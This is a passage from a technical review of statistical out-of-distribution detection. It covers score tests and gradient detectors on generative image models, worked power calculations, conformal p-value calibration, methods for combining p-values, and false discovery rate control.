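| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.683 | 0.464 | 0.598 |

The first row may be slightly too favourable because the autoencoder was tested with 30 directions, the number that also worked best in a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This choice can't explain much of the result, since the AUROC was already 0.913 with fewer than ten directions. More seriously, the encoder gradients are not true scores, so the results support using parameter gradients in general more than they support Rao's test.

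Choi and colleagues compared their layer-by-layer statistic with detectors trained on artificial outliers made by distorting normal images. They found that these detectors failed on some OOD datasets, while their statistic was robust to many kinds of change in the images. They claim state-of-the-art performance across several types of generative model.

We can't rank the four gradient methods from these papers. Kim and colleagues reached 0.93 on SVHN with an autoencoder, while Bergamin and colleagues averaged 0.78 across five retrained autoencoders. But the two studies used different networks, training and choices of weights, as well as different statistics.

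### When the score test must fail

Bergamin and colleagues use two examples to show that the score test and typicality can each fail where the other succeeds. In both, normal data have D independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's variances are fixed at their correct values and its mean is fitted perfectly, so the score of an input x is x. For n inputs, S is the squared length of their sum, divided by n, while typicality measures how far their average squared length is from D.

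In the case that favours the score test, two inputs come from a source that produces only positive coordinates, each a standard normal variable with any minus sign removed. Removing the sign doesn't change a coordinate's square, so the squared lengths keep their usual distribution and typicality can't detect anything. But the coordinates now have mean √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the sum of the two inputs tends to be longer, and the mean of S rises from D to D(1 + 2/π). For D = 3,072, that is an increase of about 1,956, or 25 standard deviations.

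Typicality does better on the jammed instrument, which now returns zero in every coordinate. S is zero for this input, so the AUROC of S is also zero. The squared length of an ordinary input is about 3,072 with a standard deviation of 78, so under the typicality test the jammed input is 39 standard deviations from the mean.

The score test needs a pair of inputs to succeed in the first case. For a single input, S in this model is the squared length of x, which has the same distribution with or without the minus signs. The log-likelihood is −S/2 plus a constant, so flagging a large S is the same as flagging a low likelihood and has the same weaknesses.

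This equivalence may explain why the score statistic failed on some real images. Bergamin and colleagues also fitted two much simpler models to CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN. One was probabilistic PCA, a normal distribution that varies mainly in a limited number of directions. With this model, the AUROC was 0.04–0.08 for flagging low likelihood, 0.08–0.13 for the score statistic and 0.85–0.89 for typicality. With the other model, a mixture of 50 or 100 normal distributions, the score statistic reached 0.33–0.35. Bergamin and colleagues attribute the failure to how poorly both models describe CIFAR-10. But even a well-fitted normal model would give a low S to images near its centre, and SVHN's high likelihood under probabilistic PCA suggests that its images lie there.

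If an OOD source has the same best-fitting parameters as the normal data, as the jammed instrument does, its mean score is also zero, so larger batches generally don't help the score test detect it.

### No test is best against every alternative

Bergamin and colleagues report that Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no single-input test is best against every alternative. For any test that flags 5% of normal inputs, the OOD inputs could all come from a different region that also contains 5% of normal inputs but none that the test flags. The test would then miss every OOD input, while a test that flags exactly that region would catch them all with the same false-alarm rate.

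For the laboratory instrument with known σ, the score test flags readings more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, as 5% of normal readings are. Another 5% lie within 0.063 standard deviations of the mean. If a faulty instrument produced only readings within that range, the score test would flag none of them, but a test designed to flag that range would flag them all.

The theorem does not rule out tests that work well against the alternatives a user cares about. Dauncey and colleagues respond to it by trying to detect only OOD data whose content differs in meaning from the training data. This excludes artificial sources like the one above, but it makes the target harder to define mathematically.

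Bergamin and colleagues therefore combine the p-values of the score test and the typicality test. On the validation images of one PixelCNN++ model, the two statistics had a correlation of only −0.014, so they appear to carry different information. The combination had a higher AUROC than either test alone in 11 of the 15 single-image experiments. In the other four, its AUROC was at most 0.05 below that of the better test. Users don't know in advance which test will be better, so it may be worth accepting a small loss to guard against the large one that could come from choosing the worse test.

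### The cost of testing every weight

Testing many parameters at once reduces power against a change in any particular direction. The Glow model used by Dauncey and colleagues has about 44 million parameters. If S followed a chi-squared distribution, its mean would be 44 million and its standard deviation √(2 × 44,000,000), or about 9,380. The threshold for a 5% test would lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. For a power of one half, the noncentrality λ must raise the mean of S to that threshold, so

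λ ≈ 1.645 × 9,380 ≈ 15,400.

A test of one known direction needs a λ of 3.84 for the same power, and a test of 30 directions needs about 15. The full test therefore needs a signal about 4,000 times as large as a test of the right direction alone, and about 1,000 times as large as a test of 30 directions that include it.

For small departures, λ is about 2n times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the OOD source from the fitted model. With a single image, a λ of 15,400 corresponds to a divergence of 7,700 nats, or 3.6 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values. That departure is far too large for the approximation to be accurate, but it shows that a full test of one image has almost no power against subtle changes. With a batch of 100 images, a divergence of 77 nats per image, or 0.036 bits per pixel value, would give the same λ.

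Yet the tests do detect some single images in the experiments. The calculation assumes that unusual data change the mean of the score but not its covariance, whereas an unusual image can also have a larger gradient in every direction. If every component of the score grew by 1%, S would rise by about 2%, or 880,000, which is 57 times the shift needed above.

Ordinary images also differ in gradient size, so the threshold has to be higher than the chi-squared one. If the standard deviation of S among ordinary images were 10% of its mean, a calibrated 5% test would need a threshold about 7 million above the mean. An unusual image would need a gradient about 8% larger than usual to reach it. The variation between ordinary images would then limit detection much more than the number of parameters does.

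Bergamin and colleagues noticed that the score statistic tended to do worse in models with more parameters, and they suspect that the diagonal approximation to the Fisher information is the cause. The larger models were also the ones trained on colour photographs, so the experiments can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of harder data. Kim and colleagues got good results with 30 directions, which suggests that testing fewer directions can help, as long as unusual images have large gradients in the directions tested.

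### Do gradients add anything?

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) argued that gradients are surprisingly useful for detecting unusual inputs and proposed GradNorm, a detector that measures how strongly a classifier's weights would have to change to make its prediction uniform across all classes. A confident prediction is far from uniform and produces a large gradient, so GradNorm flags inputs with small gradients, whereas a score test flags inputs with large ones.

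Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, argue that the gradient itself contributes nothing here. Let hₐ be the signals entering the classifier's last layer and p_k its predicted probability for class k out of C. The derivative of GradNorm's loss with respect to the weight from signal a to class k is hₐ(p_k − 1/C). Adding up the absolute values over all the weights in the layer gives

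(Σ |hₐ|) × (Σ |p_k − 1/C|).

Huang and colleagues had derived this formula themselves. It shows that GradNorm is the total size of the signals multiplied by a measure of confidence, and a user can get both without computing any gradient.

Igoe and colleagues compared gradient detectors with gradient-free ones on classifiers trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using all six pairings. The confidence measure alone had an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.906 for GradNorm and 0.926 for the best of the other gradient detectors. These differences are small compared with the variation between pairings, so they are better evidence that gradients are unnecessary on these tasks than that they are harmful.

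For a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, confidence alone averaged 0.816, worse than GradNorm's 0.864. Multiplying the size of the signals by a different function of the classifier's outputs gave 0.879, again without gradients. A tuned version reached 0.917, although Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned it on the test data.

They also tested the idea that unusual inputs have large gradients because the network would need to learn new features to fit them. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer. They designed a detector in which the network had to fit the new input while keeping its correct answers on training images. The detector averaged 0.925 with last-layer gradients and 0.787 with gradients from the whole network.

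One of their results shows how little an AUROC can mean. They tested the squared length of the average gradient of log p_k, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. This average is exactly zero for every input, because a score has mean zero under the model. Yet they reported AUROCs of 0.73 for the whole network and 0.74 for the last layer. If the program computed the formula as written, the detector was ranking images by rounding errors.

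The criticism doesn't apply directly to the score test, because GradNorm's gradient uses an artificial label, whereas the gradient of log p(x; θ) in a generative model is the actual score of the observed input. Dauncey and colleagues place Igoe and colleagues' work in a separate literature on classifiers, and note that their own proof about re-encoding doesn't directly apply there. Their experiments also provide some evidence against the criticism, since layer-wise gradients beat the gradient-free typicality test in 17 of 20 single-image comparisons with Glow.

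Part of the criticism still applies. In any fully connected layer, the squared length of one image's gradient is the squared length of the input signals times that of the output derivatives. A large gradient may therefore just mean that the layer's input signals are large, which a user could measure without computing derivatives. Researchers would have to compare the score statistic with signal sizes in the same generative model to find out whether this matters.

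Comparisons with stronger gradient-free methods are mixed. Kim and colleagues' method beat input complexity by only 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but by 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Dauncey and colleagues compared gradient lengths with published results for input complexity on FashionMNIST and MNIST. Gradient lengths did slightly better with a PixelCNN model (0.979 versus 0.967) and much worse with Glow (0.819 versus 0.998).

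Some newer detectors with "score" or "gradient" in their names, such as SCOPED and Gradient Short-Circuit, use gradients with respect to inputs or internal features. Rao's test uses gradients with respect to parameters, so the results of these detectors, good or bad, are not evidence about how well it works.

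## How can false alarms be controlled without the chi-squared distribution?

A user can set a threshold for S without knowing its distribution by computing S on normal examples kept out of training and ranking a new input's score among theirs. This rank gives a conformal p-value, which controls the false-alarm rate for any statistic, however poorly the model fits, as long as new normal inputs resemble the held-out ones.

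### Ranking a new input among held-out examples

The held-out normal examples form the calibration set. If it contains c examples, the method has four steps:

1. Train the network, choose the matrix that replaces I and fix every other detail of S without using the calibration set.
2. Compute S for each calibration example.
3. Compute S for the new input and count the calibration examples whose value is at least as large.
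4. Report p = (1 + count)/(c + 1).

The proof requires only that a normal new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the new input's S equally likely to take any place when we sort all c + 1 values. The input's p-value is at most k/(c + 1) only if its S is among the k largest, which happens with probability k/(c + 1), or less if there are ties. A user who flags p-values of 0.05 or below therefore flags at most 5% of normal inputs.

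This argument doesn't involve the likelihood or the number of parameters. Stopping the optimiser early, using a wrong model or replacing I with a diagonal matrix affects the calibration examples and new normal inputs in the same way.

Bergamin and colleagues set aside 3,000 images for calibration when they trained on FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10. With c = 3,000, if 29 calibration images have a larger S than a new image, the new image's p-value is 30/3,001, or about 0.01. The smallest possible p-value is 1/3,001, or about 0.00033, so a test at the 0.01% level could never flag an image.

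To test batches, the user must compute S on calibration batches of the same size. Dividing 3,000 images into separate batches of 100 gives only 30 values of S, so the smallest possible p-value rises to 1/31, or about 0.032.

Training images can't replace the calibration set, because the network may have partly memorised them. Using the calibration set to decide when to stop training would also break the guarantee.

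### Simulating data from the fitted model

The parametric bootstrap, the simulation method that Lemonte and Ferrari used for their regression models, compares the new input with inputs generated by the fitted model rather than with calibration examples. It corrects the error that comes from testing only one input. It can also produce very small p-values, because a user can generate as many inputs as time allows.

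Setting the threshold with readings simulated from the model can't correct for a wrong model. Suppose a laboratory instrument's model has variance 1 but its readings have variance 2. Simulated readings give the same 5% threshold as the chi-squared table, 3.84, so the false-alarm rate is still 16.6%. Held-out real readings give a threshold of about 7.68, which brings the rate down to 5%.

Simulation from one fitted network also does not account for errors in its weights. To include those errors, a user would have to simulate training sets and retrain the network on each, which is rarely practical for a large network.

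### Two different chi-squared distributions

Bergamin and colleagues compute p-values for the score test and the typicality test from held-out images, then combine the two with Fisher's method, which R. A. Fisher published in 1925. The chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom in their paper comes from this method, not from Rao's theorem.

If a p-value p is uniform between 0 and 1, then −2 ln p has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. For two independent p-values,

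X² = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂)

therefore has 4 degrees of freedom, whatever the number of parameters in the network. Two p-values of 0.05 give X² = 11.98 and a combined p-value of 0.017.

Bergamin and colleagues checked this for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST. On normal test images, the p-values of both tests looked uniform, and the histogram of X² followed the chi-squared curve. We can learn little about the model from the uniform p-values, because ranking against held-out images should produce uniform p-values for any statistic. The match between X² and the chi-squared curve is better evidence, since it also depends on how the two tests are related.

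They also took the correlation of −0.014 between the two statistics as evidence that the tests are independent, but zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship. Suppose p₁ is uniform, and p₂ equals p₁ half the time and 1 − p₁ otherwise. The correlation is zero, yet the two p-values are often small together. Fisher's method would then have a false-alarm rate of 5.5% at the nominal 5% level, 1.9% at 1% and 0.50% at 0.1%. An error like this in the far tail is easy to miss in a histogram that looks right.

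### Combining tests that are not independent

A user can avoid assuming independence by ranking an input's X² against the values from held-out data, instead of comparing it with the chi-squared distribution. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) does this for image classifiers, whose layers each contain many channels that respond to different visual patterns.

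They reduce each channel's response to its maximum and compute a p-value from training images of the same class. They combine the channels in a layer with Simes' method, which multiplies the i-th smallest of K p-values by K/i and takes the lowest result. This works well when only a few channels respond unusually. After converting each layer's result to a p-value, they combine the layers with Fisher's method, which better detects weak signals spread over many layers. Finally, they rank the combined value against the values for held-out images. Only this last step has to be valid, so correlations between layers don't invalidate the final p-value. The same step would give valid p-values for the layer-wise detectors of Dauncey and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues.

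Haroush and colleagues compare an image with others of one class, so they need to know the image's class. If the user flags an image only when its p-value is at most 5% for every class, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Using only the class that the network predicts gives a weaker guarantee, because the prediction may be wrong. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, their bound on the false-alarm rate is then 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 9.75%.

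In their main benchmark, Haroush and colleagues used only training images, to make the comparison with other methods fair. They acknowledge that this removes the guarantee, but report that detection barely changed when they used held-out images.

Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, also calibrate the final combined value. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, they combined 24 measurements per image. Their own combination rule reached an average AUROC of 0.968 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.967 for Fisher's method and 0.955 for the smallest p-value alone.

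Another option is to combine p-values with a rule that is valid under any dependence between them. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), which detects OOD inputs to specialised language models, uses such rules to merge p-values from several layers. The simplest one multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This protection can reduce power. For example, two p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.10 under this rule, compared with 0.017 under Fisher's method.

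### Flagging many inputs at once

When normal inputs vastly outnumber unusual ones, most flags can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of flags that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no flags.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) in 1995. To keep the FDR at or below α among N inputs, the user sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/N, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. A p-value threshold of t would flag at most about Nt normal inputs. If it flags k inputs in total, the estimated share of false flags is at most Nt/k, and the procedure picks the highest threshold that keeps Nt/k at or below α.

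With a small calibration set, the procedure cannot flag just a few inputs. If c = 3,000, N = 10,000 and α = 0.1, even the smallest possible p-value is low enough only when k is at least 34, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least 34. To find 100 unusual inputs among a million at the same α, a user would need about 100,000 calibration examples, even if S perfectly separated the unusual inputs from the rest.

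### Why control failed on CIFAR-10

Bergamin and colleagues applied the procedure to their combined p-values. For a model trained on FashionMNIST, they report that it worked, because the share of normal images flagged stayed below α. That share is the false-alarm rate, while the FDR also depends on how many unusual images the test catches, so their plot doesn't directly show that the procedure controlled the FDR.

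For a model trained on CIFAR-10, they report that the procedure controlled false alarms only when α was above 0.2. At lower levels it flagged just five images, all of them normal. They say this is expected because the test separates the datasets less well.

Low power can't fully explain the result, because the procedure's guarantee doesn't depend on power. A weak test should usually flag nothing. With valid p-values and α = 0.05, a batch in which every flag is false should occur at most 5% of the time.

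A more likely cause is how Bergamin and colleagues compute p-values. They use the share of validation images with a value at least as large, without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator. An image that exceeds all 3,000 validation images on either test then has a p-value of zero, which makes X² infinite, so the procedure flags it at every α. After they set aside the validation images, 7,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images remained. About 7,000/3,001, or 2.3, of these should exceed every validation image on each test. That makes about 4.7 for the two tests together, close to the five false flags. Haroush and colleagues add the 1 to avoid p-values of zero.

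### The effect of sharing one calibration set

Even with the correct formula, the p-values of different inputs are not independent when they are computed from the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few large values, every new input gets a p-value that is too small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the p-values of two normal inputs have a correlation of 1/(c + 2), where c is the number of calibration examples. With 3,000 examples the correlation is only 0.00033, but it can matter when a test combines thousands of inputs.

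A user might apply Fisher's method across N inputs to test whether any of them is unusual, whereas Bergamin and colleagues use it to combine two tests of the same input. If the N p-values are computed from the same c calibration examples, they are dependent, which multiplies the variance of the combined statistic by about 1 + N/c. Bates and colleagues calculate that when N is three times c, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% in large samples.

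The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite this dependence. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the procedure tolerates a form of positive dependence, in which a larger p-value for one normal input makes larger p-values for the others more likely. Conformal p-values from a shared calibration set have this property.

The FDR is an average, so the share of false flags in a particular batch can be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share that hold for all thresholds at once, so a user can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

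### How much one calibration set can mislead

The guarantee for a single input also averages over possible calibration sets. Once a user has chosen a set, the false-alarm rate is fixed but unknown. If S has a continuous distribution, this rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. The table shows the consequences for c = 3,000.

| Nominal false-alarm rate | Actual rate for the middle 95% of calibration sets | Highest p-value to flag for 90% confidence |
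|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2%–5.8% | 0.045 |
| 1% | 0.7%–1.4% | 0.0077 |
| 0.1% | 0.02%–0.24% | 0.00033 |

The last column follows Reehorst and Schniter's method, which lowers the p-value threshold until at least 90% of calibration sets would have an actual false-alarm rate no higher than the nominal one. For the 0.1% test, this means flagging only inputs that score higher than all 3,000 calibration examples.

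Bates and colleagues offer a stronger correction that holds at all thresholds at once, so a user can safely apply other procedures to the corrected p-values. With 3,000 examples and 90% confidence, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.00033 to about 0.0015, so a test at the 0.1% level would never flag anything.

### What calibration leaves unchanged

Calibration does not make S better at detecting unusual inputs. Since the p-value falls as S rises, it ranks inputs in the same order as S, apart from ties. The jammed instrument that always returns θ₀ still has S = 0, so its p-value is 1. A statistic that gave every input the same value would also have valid p-values, all equal to 1, and would detect nothing.

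*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates three detectors separately, each to a 5% false-alarm rate, and accepts an input only if all three accept it. According to the paper, this calibration does not guarantee that the combined false-alarm rate stays at 5%, or that every out-of-distribution input is detected. In the worst case, no two detectors raise a false alarm on the same input, and together they reject 15% of normal inputs.

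Calibration also doesn't ensure the same false-alarm rate for every kind of normal input. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, a 5% test could flag half of one class and none of the others. Calibrating each class separately fixes this, but 3,000 calibration examples then leave only 300 per class, which raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.0033.

When the relevant context is continuous, a user can give more weight to calibration examples from similar contexts. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals, which peak around 8:00 and 18:00, so a count that is normal at one hour may be strange at another. Weighting reduces the effective number of calibration examples. The paper's method partly compensates by also using the new inputs to estimate what is normal in each context. The resulting p-values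 are valid but may lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs, so the method uses a modified procedure to control the FDR.

### When normal data drift

If normal inputs change after calibration, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose S has a roughly Gaussian distribution across normal images, with a standard deviation of 10% of its mean. If a new camera makes every gradient 5% larger, S rises by about 10%, and a test calibrated to flag 5% of normal images flags about 29% of them.

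A correction exists for the case where some kinds of input become more common but each kind still looks the same. Let w(x) be the probability density of input x among normal data now, divided by its density at calibration. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives a weighted p-value that it credits to Jin and Candès. In the notation used here, it is

p = [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ)·1{Sᵢ ≥ S}] / [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ)],

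where the sums run over the calibration examples and 1{Sᵢ ≥ S} is 1 if example i has a value at least as large as the new input's, and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes how this correction can lose power. Suppose the weights of 3,000 calibration examples add up to 3,000, and the new input has a weight of 100 because inputs of its kind have become 100 times more common. Its p-value can't fall below 100/3,100, or 0.032, however large its S is, so a 1% test can never flag it. Multiplying the new input's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1 allows smaller p-values, but the test may then flag an input on one run but not the next.

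The user must also know w, and usually has to estimate it from recent inputs. If some of those inputs are OOD, the estimate may count them as a kind of normal input that has become more common. That would raise their p-values and make the test more likely to miss them.
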